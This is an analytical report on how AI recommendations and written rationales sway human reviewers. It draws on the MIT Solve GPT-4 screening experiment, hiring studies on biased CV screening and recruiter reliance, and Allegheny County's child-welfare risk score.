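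The recommendations came from GPT-4, which assessed each proposal separately on each criterion. Its prompt included one earlier proposal that had passed and one that had failed. It wrote out its reasoning and then gave a probability that the proposal met the criterion. Because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, Lane and colleagues treated any probability below 75% as a fail, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. The prompt also limited passes to proposals that clearly met the criterion, and for the fifth criterion it required very high quality. Under these strict settings, GPT-4 recommended advancing 20 proposals and rejecting 28.

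The experiment had three conditions: no recommendation, a black-box recommendation that gave a pass or fail on each criterion, and the same type of recommendation with a rationale of around 200 words. Each participant worked under two of the three, in random order, and screened 5 to 15 proposals under each. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. Participants received $15 to $20 or course credit, regardless of the quality of their decisions.

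Screeners could always open the full proposal. Lane and colleagues also describe a tab with an AI-written summary, apparently available in all three conditions. Screeners in the "human-only" condition therefore got no AI recommendations but could still read an AI summary. This doesn't distort the comparison between conditions, since everyone had the same tab, but some of the "unaided" decisions may have depended on which details the summary included.

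### More rejections on subjective criteria

The table gives the share of decisions in which screeners rejected the proposal, calculated from the paper's estimates. The numbers of proposals in the first column are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Black-box recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance (20 proposals) | 22.0% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
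| Reject on objective criteria (11 proposals) | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on subjective criteria (17 proposals) | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, screeners who did not see its recommendation agreed only 24% of the time. Seeing a recommendation without a rationale raised rejections by 20.3 percentage points, and seeing one with a rationale raised them by 31.8. The difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.006). On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference.

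That p-value appears to be calculated as if every decision were independent, although the decisions concern only 17 proposals. One or two unusually convincing rationales could account for much of the effect. However, the gap was much the same when Lane and colleagues adjusted for differences between proposals and between screeners.

The contrast between subjective and objective criteria is less secure. A rationale can only change the decisions of people who still disagree after seeing the bare recommendation. When the model recommended rejection on subjective criteria, reviewers still disagreed in 56% of decisions, and the rationale changed about a fifth of those. On objective criteria they disagreed in only 18%, so changing a fifth would have raised agreement by less than four percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The same holds for recommendations to advance,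 where only 12% still disagreed. Rationales may therefore matter more on subjective criteria partly because people and the model disagree more often there. The risk to an organisation is the same either way, but it should expect that risk wherever its reviewers and software often disagree, including on criteria it considers factual.

Screeners who rejected a proposal also had to name the criterion it failed. For proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective criteria, screeners rejected on a subjective criterion in about 11% of decisions without a recommendation, 34% with a black-box recommendation and 43% with a rationale. They rejected on an objective criterion in about 12% of decisions in all three conditions. Screeners evidently adopted the model's type of objection along with its verdict, rather than just becoming harsher in general.

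Screeners without recommendations advanced 68% of proposals, far more than MIT Solve could use, so a push towards rejection brought screeners closer to the organisation's own standard. These results do not yet show over-reliance. Checking whether the push also made screeners reject the wrong proposals requires a reference verdict to compare their decisions with.

### Experts and students

Only 72 of the 228 participants had a connection with MIT Solve: 20 were staff, and 52 were judges or other affiliates. The other 156, the community screeners, were 113 undergraduates from a business course and 43 students and recent graduates from a leadership programme. They made 58% of the decisions, yet *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes all 228 participants as experienced evaluators. The label "expert" was also loose, since it meant a connection with MIT Solve, not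 knowledge of health care.

The effect appeared among experts as well as students, so it matters to organisations with experienced staff. For proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective criteria, a black-box recommendation raised experts' rejections by 12.3 points and a recommendation with a rationale raised them by 26.6. For community screeners, the increases were 23.4 and 34.4 points. Experts seem to have been somewhat less swayed by the black-box recommendation, but adding the rationale raised their rejections by a further 14 points, compared with 11 for community screeners.

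Neither difference between the groups is statistically significant, so the data cannot establish whether experts are more or less susceptible. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), a conference version of the same work, also reports an influence on subjective assessments at every level of expertise. A larger sample would have allowed a more precise comparison. Innovation Growth Lab's trial registry lists what appears to be the same experiment, with around 400 planned participants.

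Experts did respond less than community screeners when GPT-4 recommended advancing a proposal and gave a rationale. Their approvals rose by only 3 points, compared with about 16 for community screeners. The favourable write-up may have given community screeners reassurance that experts, who knew the competition, did not need.

How much people said they trusted the AI made no significant difference to how far its subjective rejections swayed them, so an organisation can't assume that sceptical reviewers are less easily swayed.

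### What the clicks reveal about checking

Software recorded how often screeners clicked while examining each proposal, in every session except the one with MIT Solve's own staff. Lane and colleagues report that when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override the rejection, especially if they had read a rationale. The researchers interpret this as a sign of scrutiny.

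Their own estimates support a weaker claim. Without a recommendation, screeners who clicked more were much more likely to reject these proposals. With a rationale, the link was only about a quarter as strong but ran in the same direction, so screeners who clicked more overrode the AI slightly less often. They also agreed with the AI more often on subjective rejections, whether or not they saw a rationale.

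Part of the link may be mechanical, because rejecting a proposal took an extra click to select a failed criterion. Click counts also don't show whether a screener opened the budget or the AI's reasons, and someone who reads one long page carefully hardly clicks at all. Even if careful screeners did click more, the disagreement may have caused the clicking, because screeners chose how much to click and those who already doubted the recommendation may have gone looking for evidence.

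Screeners took about as long with rationales as without them, so time spent reading a rationale left less time for everything else. If the rationales for all five criteria ran to 200 words each, reading them in full would take about four minutes, well over the time limit. Screeners must have skimmed the rationales, the proposal or both. A programme officer with an hour for each proposal would not be under this time pressure, and the experiment can't show how she would respond to the same text. In a later conference paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) suggest that screeners used the coherence of a rationale as a shortcut, and followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria. In a working paper of the same title, Lane and Boussioux (2025)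 link the greater reliance on AI to the high mental load of rapid screening.

A 2026 revision of the original working paper makes a stronger claim. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and innovation, summarises the revision as finding that screeners with rationales engaged less with the proposals and used the rationale instead of checking independently. In the 2024 version, the number of clicks had differed only marginally between conditions (p = 0.09). The stronger claim fits the timing data, but the same experiment supported a more hopeful interpretation in 2024.

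### Whether the decisions improved

The findings on decision quality also differ between versions of the work. In the 2024 version, Lane and colleagues examined decision quality in a supplementary analysis. Judges from MIT Solve each rated six of the 48 proposals, and the researchers compared the average ratings of the proposals that screeners advanced with those of the proposals they rejected. A wider gap means that screeners were better at separating strong proposals from weak ones.

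| Judges' rating | Gap with no recommendation | Gap with black-box recommendation | Gap with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Lane and colleagues concluded that black-box recommendations led to better selections than either no recommendations or recommendations with rationales. The improvement over no recommendations is clear, but the advantage over recommendations with rationales is at most 0.07 of a point, reverses on feasibility and could easily be due to chance.

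This analysis got little attention at first. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the 2024 paper, presented the higher rejection rate as a gain in rigour and called screeners with AI help more discerning. But rejecting more proposals makes screeners stricter, not necessarily better at telling strong proposals from weak ones.

The 2025 conference paper was more critical. It reported that screeners made better decisions with either kind of AI help than without AI, but that adding rationales did not improve decisions further, even though screeners followed the AI more. It also raised the possibility that rationales lead screeners to reject promising unconventional proposals more often.

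By 2026 the paper's conclusion was firmer. De Freitas and colleagues report that the revised version found that black-box recommendations improved decisions compared with no AI help, but the same recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales also didn't improve discernment, and they made productive overrides less likely. Wright quotes the paper as saying that rationales led screeners to follow recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives". *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, adds that the reference verdict came from four human experts and that false positives fell. Neither Wright nor Okoone says how much false negatives increased, so an organisation can't use their accounts to estimate how many good proposals it might lose.

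The finding may have changed because the measure of decision quality changed. Rejecting a middling proposal that the judges scored slightly above the rest barely changes the average rating, but it counts as a full error against the panel's yes-or-no verdict. A general shift towards rejection could therefore look acceptable on the ratings and poor against the panel. Rationales did not lead to better decisions overall than black-box recommendations in any of the versions. That result is more dependable than the claim that rationales cancel the whole benefit of AI help, because that claim depends on the panel.

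Four experts can also be wrong, or share the same tastes. De Freitas and colleagues report that rationales had most influence on borderline cases, where they consider human judgement most valuable. Another panel would also be most likely to reach a different verdict on these cases, so some of the recorded false negatives may be proposals that would divide reasonable experts. The foundation could check this by having a second panel judge the same cases independently.

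### Why recommendations to reject gain more from a rationale

Without a rationale, a recommendation to advance a proposal changed nearly half of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it, compared with about a quarter for a recommendation to reject on subjective criteria. Adding a rationale had no effect for recommendations to advance but a considerable effect for subjective rejections. This is partly because so few people still disagreed with the recommendations to advance, but there are also reasons to expect the difference.

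In interviews, MIT Solve's screeners said that people often give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when there is no clear reason to reject it. A rationale for rejection gives them that reason, while a rationale for advancing the proposal is redundant because they would have advanced it anyway.

The competition's rules also favour rejection, because a proposal has to pass all five criteria to advance. One good argument against the well sensors, such as the thin maintenance plan, is enough to reject them, so a defender has to answer every objection. Psychology may contribute too. Okoone reports that the researchers point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, and that rejection can feel easier to justify because it commits no money and preserves the status quo.

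If the benefit of the doubt is the main cause, the asymmetry should shrink or reverse where reviewers reject by default. An employer with 500 applicants for one job needs a reason to pick someone, so a favourable rationale might have more influence there. The MIT Solve experiment can't test this, because it paired a strict model with lenient people. Lane and colleagues warn that results may differ where human and AI standards are closer together or further apart. The experiment also used only one model, from 2024, and one health challenge, and screeners could not question the model about its reasons.

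### The risk to unconventional proposals

An unfamiliar idea is easy to argue against because it has no track record, its costs are uncertain and nobody has shown that people want it. A language model can turn these points into a sensible paragraph about almost any new project, and every point may be true. De Freitas and colleagues cite research showing that people associate novelty with impracticality even when they say they value creativity, and that evaluators under heavy load are less likely to prefer highly novel ideas. A fluent list of doubts would strengthen a reviewer's existing prejudice against novelty.

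The model can also pass on the prejudices of earlier reviewers. GPT-4's prompts included examples of proposals MIT Solve had accepted and rejected the year before. De Freitas and colleagues warn that software trained on past decisions can pick up a panel's unspoken idea of what looks promising and apply it to every new case. A new colleague with different tastes can challenge a panel's preference, but the same preference is harder to notice in a recommendation that looks neutral.

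There is little direct evidence that rationales harm unconventional proposals. The 2025 paper says only that they "may" increase rejections of such proposals. The judges' ratings from 2024 are somewhat reassuring because the proposals that screeners advanced stood out more for innovativeness with AI help than without it, even when the AI gave a rationale. But averages can hide the loss of a few exceptional projects, and judges who share the same preferences would not have rated those projects highly anyway. The foundation would learn more by asking a separate panel to identify unusual proposals beforehand, then comparing how often reviewers reject them with and without rationales.

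### When more caution is worth having

Rejecting more proposals saves reading time but loses some good ones, and the foundation can roughly estimate both effects. If the MIT Solve figures held for its 2,000 proposals, the AI would recommend rejecting about 708 on subjective criteria, and officers who saw rationales would reject about 81 more of these than officers who saw only the recommendations. Suppose the expert panel disagrees with 40% of the recommendations to reject (an invented figure), and officers follow right and wrong ones equally often, in line with the finding that rationales did not improve discernment. The rationales would then save about 49 unnecessary full readings, but they would also lead officers to reject about 32 proposals that deserved one.

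In general, if *q* is the share of these recommendations that are wrong, the extra rejections are worthwhile only when

*q* × cost of a false negative < (1 − *q*) × cost of a false positive

With *q* at 40%, wrongly rejecting a proposal would have to be less than one and a half times as bad for the foundation as reading one unnecessarily. That could be true, because most proposals that deserve a reading still don't win a grant. If the foundation reads 1,000 in full and funds 40, only one or two of the 32 would have been winners, and the next-best projects would take their places. The loss is serious mainly when a few projects are worth far more than the rest, and competitions for new ideas are often held to find such projects.

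Other organisations may welcome the extra caution. Okoone reports that the researchers name quality control, compliance screening and fraud detection as areas where rationales could usefully support conservative decisions. Retesting a sound component takes a factory inspector a few minutes, but passing a cracked one may cause an accident. Wrongly flagging a payment can also do little harm if a colleague examines it before anyone acts. But if the flag freezes the customer's account straight away, the customer may wait weeks for a review.

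## Hiring: shortlists, scores and written reasons

Employers screen candidates much as MIT Solve screens proposals, but usually over more stages. AI output at an early stage affects which candidates later reviewers see and what they read about them. Most hiring experiments cover only CV screening, and vary the AI's recommendation rather than the written reasons for it.

### What the AI supplies at each stage

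For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States about their use of generative AI and examined the hiring software the recruiters mentioned. The table draws mainly on the study's findings and adds typical subjective criteria.

| Stage | What the AI supplies | What the reviewer still sees | Subjective criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Job description, search terms, a list of matching people | Only the people on the list | "Potential", relevance of past work |
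| CV screening | A percentage match, a pass or fail, a summary | The AI output, and the CV if she opens it | "Strong background" |
| Interview scoring | Questions, a scoring guide, a transcript, a summary of the answers | The candidate, or only the summary if a colleague held the interview | "Communication", motivation |
| Shortlist | Scorecards with text from AI summaries, sometimes a proposed shortlist | The scorecards, and the full record if she looks for it | Overall promise |
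| Final choice | Usually nothing new | The finalists and their files | "Fit" with the team |

AI can influence a hiring decision before anyone has applied. One director of recruitment described using Google's Gemini to turn a conversation with a hiring manager into interview questions and a scoring guide. His team once ranked candidates wrongly because they didn't notice that the seventh item in an AI-written guide did not belong. A mistake like this is hard to spot because it affects every candidate's score, so none looks odd.

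During sourcing, a recruiter can't reconsider people the software leaves off her list. Screening can have a similar problem. One recruiter said she did not need to double-check her AI filter, and another moved the 15% of applicants approved by an AI agent to the next stage "almost blindly". If nobody reads the other applications, no reviewer can correct mistaken rejections.

Applicants also use AI, and some recruiters have come to distrust CVs that match the job description too closely. In experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, a formal tone raised loan approvals in two models, so a screening model could plausibly favour a CV polished by AI, even if the same polish might make a recruiter distrust it.

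At the interview stage, AI can ask the questions while people keep the decision. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed each applicant's interview and standardised test. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, although professional recruiters had forecast otherwise. The experiment varied who conducted the interview, so it doesn't show how an AI recommendation or rationale affects the person judging it.

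The recruiters in Surati and colleagues' interview study more often used AI to take notes. One pasted the AI's summary of each interview into the file for the hiring manager, and said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to the transcript. A summary limits what the manager knows about the candidate's answers, even though it contains no verdict. It is also a poor basis for judging communication, because the wording is the model's, not the candidate's.

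Surati and colleagues found no AI features for the final offer. Several recruiters saw this stage as theirs to handle because they had knowledge of the team that AI lacked. However, earlier research has linked judgements of "culture fit" to bias, and one of the recruiters worried about how much of her own bias went into them. AI can sometimes counter such bias. One chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant whom a colleague already knew, but changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who also did well on a take-home test.

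### Skewed recommendations in CV screening

Recommendations can favour one group even when nobody intends it. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulated CV screening with language models and found significant racial and gender discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues) then tested whether people correct such bias.

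The researchers recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and gave each four rounds of CV screening. The jobs covered 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three men to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him. Every remaining shortlist of three therefore included either one or two white candidates.

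The first round had no AI recommendations. The later rounds used balanced, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers created all of them. About three quarters of the moderately biased recommendations favoured one side, a rate the researchers took from tests of real models. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one side and neither from the other.

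| Recommendations | White majority on the shortlist, high-paid jobs | White majority on the shortlist, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. The 90% figure is the rate of white-majority shortlists, not the share of shortlisted people who were white. For high-paid jobs, these figures imply that when the AI recommended only white candidates, a non-white candidate's chance of an interview fell to 55%, from about 75% without AI, while a white candidate's chance rose from 75% to 95%.

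The racial effect is easy to measure because the candidates were equally qualified, but this also made it easy for participants to follow the AI. A participant who saw no difference between four good candidates could use the recommendation to break the tie without choosing a weaker one. The experiment can't show whether the same people would have passed over a clearly better candidate. Even so, routinely breaking ties this way would disadvantage the same group in every round, and a reviewer would not see the pattern in a single shortlist of three qualified men.

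In exploratory comparisons, a low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect people from its bias. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, participants who considered its recommendations poor still chose mostly white candidates about 45 percentage points less often than they did without AI. Those who considered the recommendations unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. They may have recognised the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one.

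Wilson and colleagues also asked some participants to take an implicit association test before making their choices. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person links two ideas, such as race and status. Participants who took it first made choices that were about 13 points less stereotypical, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Wilson and colleagues varied only the recommendation in their experiment and describe no written reasons for it. The experiment therefore does not show whether written reasons would have strengthened the effect or helped people notice the bias.

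### A biased system in the hands of professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found much weaker reliance among professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a lending game. HR staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

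One group of participants decided alone. Another had help from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had help from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both systems gave each applicant an overall grade and a plus or minus grade for each characteristic. With the generic system, a participant might see two pluses next to "male" and two minuses next to "female".

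Without AI, participants tended to favour women. With the fair system they favoured neither gender, and with the generic one they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. Their preferences shifted in this way although they followed neither system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

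The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and the grades openly counted gender as a reason. Participants still followed it as often as they followed the fair system. A faithful rationale can reveal a bias without persuading the reviewer to reject the recommendation. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

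Gaudeul and colleagues varied the system but always showed the grades, so they could not measure the grades' effect. Someone who saw only the generic system's overall grade might have followed it more often, because nothing would have signalled the bias, or less often, because it came without reasons. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission body, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't show which form of explanation would improve oversight.

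Several differences could explain why these professionals followed the AI much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. The professionals chose between applicants who visibly differed, had money at stake, had stated their own preferences beforehand, and knew about the bias. The two studies therefore don't establish that professional experience protects a reviewer.

### Better AI and less careful recruiters

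Recruiters may also check less when they believe the system is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out this argument in a mathematical model. An AI system gives a candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the recruiter uses it to work out the chance that the candidate is good:

chance = *p* × *s*^(*a* − 1) ÷ [*p* × *s*^(*a* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1)]

Here *p* is the share of good candidates, and *a* is the system's precision. At *a* = 1 the score contains no information, and it becomes more reliable as *a* rises. The recruiter can also check the candidate herself, which takes effort but in the model always reveals whether the candidate is good.

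Suppose half the candidates are good and one candidate scores 0.7. The chance that he is good is 84% if the scoring system has a precision of 3, and 97% if it has a precision of 5. If the recruiter values the effort of a check at a tenth of a right decision, she checks only when her chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. She therefore checks when using the weaker system and makes no mistake, but with the stronger one she accepts the score and is wrong 3% of the time. That is sensible for her because it saves effort, but her employer gets a worse decision.

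The assumption that a check always reveals the truth is reasonable for a criterion such as a professional licence, but a recruiter may misjudge "potential" even after an hour with the file.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, because the CVs came from an international survey that had measured it. Some recruiters had no AI, and the rest were told whether their AI was weaker, better or perfect. He reports that recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the weaker one, and that the effect came mainly from experienced recruiters.

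Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, finds the difference in accuracy far less impressive. By his reading, recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with a system that was right 75% of the time, and 74.4% with one that was right 85% of the time. The one-point gap between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a measure that took the recruiters' confidence into account, and only narrowly. The two groups also read different descriptions of their systems, such as "very well" instead of "well" for past performance, so wording may explain part of the result.

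Collins's figures also suggest that recruiters with the better system may have overruled it too often, even if they put in less effort. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, but they were right only 74.4% of the time. Their mistaken overrides therefore outnumbered their correct ones by about 11 per 100 CVs. Telling them to be more sceptical could have made their decisions worse. They needed to be better at judging when the AI was right or wrong, which is hard when a CV contains few clues to the ability in question.

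Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the recommendation but did not test the effect of a rationale. If his model is right, a rationale that makes a system seem more accurate than it is would also reduce checking, as higher precision does. This is an inference from Khanna and colleagues' experiment, in which medical students rated the AI as more accurate when it gave reasons.

### What is known about written reasons in hiring

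In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed decisions by 96 people who had screened job candidates and 146 who had assessed loan applications. Some participants saw how much each of the applicant's characteristics had contributed to the recommendation, while others saw general rules about how the model worked. All of them also saw the system's confidence.

When the AI was right, its high confidence nearly tripled the odds that the person decided correctly, and an explanation of the individual case raised them by 46% compared with general rules. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations of the individual case seemed to reduce over-reliance among people who said they did not particularly enjoy hard thinking, and to increase it among those who did. This finding rests on only 133 decisions and is barely statistically significant. Everyone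 in the analysis received an explanation, and the explanations were not paragraphs of reasons, so the study can't show whether adding a written rationale helps or harms.

The most direct evidence on that point is still an experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang. Participants agreed with the system more when they could see its reasoning, but they were only playing the role of hiring managers and judged sets of ratings. Karvonen and Marks found that models' rationales did not mention race or gender, but did not test how recruiters respond to those rationales.

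None of these experiments gave recruiters the same biased recommendations with and without written reasons. The claim that written reasons make recruiters more likely to accept a biased rejection therefore combines findings from separate tasks. The MIT Solve experiment supports the claim, because written reasons increased rejections on subjective criteria. But it involved proposals rather than job candidates, and recruiters may be more alert to unfairness when they can picture the person they are rejecting.

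The effect probably also depends on how much recruiters already agree with the system. Wilson and colleagues' participants matched the moderate bias without reasons, so a rationale could have added little. It could have much more effect on professionals like those in the Commission's study, who often ignored the AI. A persuasive paragraph might therefore most influence the sceptical reviewers whom an employer relies on to catch mistakes.

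### How "less aligned with the team" can carry bias

Suppose the clean-water foundation is hiring a field manager. Two applicants each have six years of experience, the same engineering degree and a record of managing similar budgets. At university, one was treasurer of the Student Union and the other was treasurer of the Black Student Union. Wilson and colleagues used this type of signal in the CVs for their study. The AI recommends interviewing the first applicant and gives this rationale for rejecting the second: "Solid field experience and budget skills, but less aligned with the team than other candidates."

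The reviewer can confirm the experience and the budget skills in a minute. Both are correct, which may make the rest of the sentence seem more reliable. She can also ask what "aligned" refers to. The model has no first-hand information about the team, so at best it is comparing the CV with the job description. If the description asks for someone who can work in remote areas for weeks at a time, she can check whether the CV suggests a problem. If she finds nothing in the CV to support the objection, she has good grounds to overrule it.

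A recruiter can learn more by comparing the two CVs to check whether the objection applies equally to the recommended candidate. This works only if the software lets her see both, because a mild remark about alignment will not seem unfair to someone reading one file at a time.

But she cannot learn from either check whether the word "Black" changed the verdict. To find out, she would have to resubmit the CV with only that word removed. Even then, an unchanged verdict would prove little about the system, because a biased model can give most candidates the same verdict either way. She would need to compare many such pairs of CVs to see a pattern.

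The phrase "aligned with the team" can also cause discrimination when the model's verdict had nothing to do with race, because it is vague enough for the reviewer to supply her own meaning. If the team's members have similar backgrounds, she may take it to mean "similar to us" and use the AI's wording to record that preference in respectable terms. The file would look the same whether the bias came from the model or from her, and either could put the employer in breach of employment law.

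If the AI had said "no" without explaining why, the recruiter would have had to find her own reason, but she might just have written "not a good fit", as recruiters did long before AI.

A more specific rationale isn't necessarily safer. A reviewer can confirm "leadership experience mainly within one community" against the CV, but the phrase treats a post as a weakness for the second candidate when it counts as an achievement for the first. Fact-checking won't reveal this, but the reviewer can find it by comparing how the same fact is judged for different candidates.

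### How much control recruiters believe they have

Most of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed felt that they controlled their hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Another insisted that her firm's AI agent did only what she told it to, and explained that she felt in control because she was still responsible. But a person can be fully accountable for a shortlist and have had little effect on who is on it.

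Surati and colleagues describe generative AI as an "invisible architect" of hiring because it shapes the questions, scoring guides and summaries that recruiters use to make decisions. The interviews make this influence plausible but don't measure it, because the researchers did not compare the same recruiter's decisions with and without AI. They also interviewed only the few people who agreed to talk, out of 560 contacted on LinkedIn and a handful of others.

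The experiments measure the AI's influence on only a narrow part of the hiring process. They partly support the recruiters' view, since professionals who saw both a recommendation and the candidate's details often overruled the AI. But overruling it often does not prove good judgement. The Commission's participants lost money by ignoring good advice, and the Commission's biased system still changed whom they chose.

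Neither the experiments nor the interviews tested recruiters' control over the earlier stages. The experiments gave participants a fixed set of candidates and criteria, while the interviewed recruiters said they let AI choose much of both, which they considered low-level work. An employer could test the effect of AI-written criteria by giving two groups of recruiters the same interview recordings, one group with a scoring guide written by colleagues and the other with a guide written by AI, and comparing whom they shortlist.

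Control also depends on being able to do the job without help. One junior recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she was trying to rely less on ChatGPT so that she could still work if she lost access to it. Another recruiter used it to write screening questions about technologies she did not understand, and said she was "just reading from a prompter". She could still reject the AI's recommendation about a candidate, but would have little basis for knowing when to do so.

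## Prioritising cases when not all can be seen

Recruiters can't reconsider people whom the software leaves off a list. The same problem arises wherever an organisation has more cases than its staff have time to review. An AI system scores or ranks each case, and staff work down the list until their time runs out. Cases further down go unread, although nobody has rejected them.

### How a rank differs from a verdict

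A case's rank, unlike a verdict on it, depends on all the other cases. Suppose the clean-water foundation also repairs wells. It receives 100 reports of faults in a month, and its engineers can visit 30 villages. An AI system ranks the reports and writes a short rationale for each. One report, from a village where several children have fallen ill, is rightly ranked 25th. According to the rationale, it isn't higher because the village has a second well and the illness could have other causes. Both reasons are true, and the coordinator who sets the final order finds them convincing and moves the report down to 40th. The reports ranked 26th to 40th each move up one place, so the one that was 31st, about a stiff pump handle, gets the visit instead.

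The foundation's monthly figures would look normal, because the engineers would still visit 30 villages and find a fault in each. Their capacity is fixed, so the number of villages left out would still be 70. In the MIT Solve experiment, by contrast, rationales raised the share of proposals that screeners rejected, which an organisation could notice.

People tend to discover mistakes near the top of a list during the work itself, but they may never challenge the rationale for a low rank. The engineer who visits the stiff pump can see that it could have waited. Nobody goes to the village at number 40, so nobody discovers that its second well is dry for half the year.

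A change in rank affects who gets a visit only if it moves a report across the cut-off. A report that drops from 5 to 20 still gets a visit, and one that drops from 45 to 60 would not have had one anyway. Waiting does not necessarily help either. If unvisited reports stay in the queue and 100 similar ones arrive the next month, the village at number 40 will fall to about number 49, behind about 39 of the new reports and nine left over from the first month.

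Fixed capacity protects against one effect of AI rationales. If rationales make every case look slightly less deserving, reviewers who give verdicts will reject more cases, but the order of a queue will stay the same. Rationales change the order only when they are more persuasive about some cases than others. Unconventional proposals could therefore still suffer, since they are easier to argue against than familiar ones.

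### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence from real decisions comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that turns hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely it is that a child will be placed outside the home or that someone will report the family again. Workers see this black-box recommendation without any reasons for it. If the predicted risk of placement is very high, the tool also shows a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

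For some time, a fault made the tool read certain items in the records as zero, which gave many families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the model should have produced, using 11,802 reports. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score was too low and to about 30% of the others. Investigators' findings supported these choices. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others.

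Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of families with a mistaken flag, compared with 66% of all flagged families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a re-analysis with the same main title, counted only 41 mistaken flags, too few to establish whether workers recognised them. When workers investigated these families, the county seemed less likely to find that they needed help. The researchers see this as a hint of over-reliance where workers needed a supervisor to overrule the tool.

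The re-analysis also complicates the more favourable result. The fault did not affect families at random, and those whose displayed score was too low seem to have been at greater risk than others with the same correct score. Workers may therefore have responded to an alarming call without noticing that the score was wrong. Still, they clearly did not follow the tool blindly. By the paper's counts, the fault hid the flag in more than two thirds of the cases that should have had one, and workers investigated those families about as often as the correctly flagged ones.

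They did not ignore the tool either. After its introduction, the share of cases investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that met the criterion for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

Fogliato and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the highest-scoring families. It would have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, a smaller gap. Using updated county data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that decisions based on the tool alone would have been more racially unequal than the workers' decisions.

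Unlike the well-repair coordinator, Allegheny's workers had the advantage of considering the call itself before deciding, so even a family with a score of 1 got some human attention. The county's human services department says call screeners always have discretion over how to use the score and weigh it alongside other information about the family (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

### Later trials of risk scores

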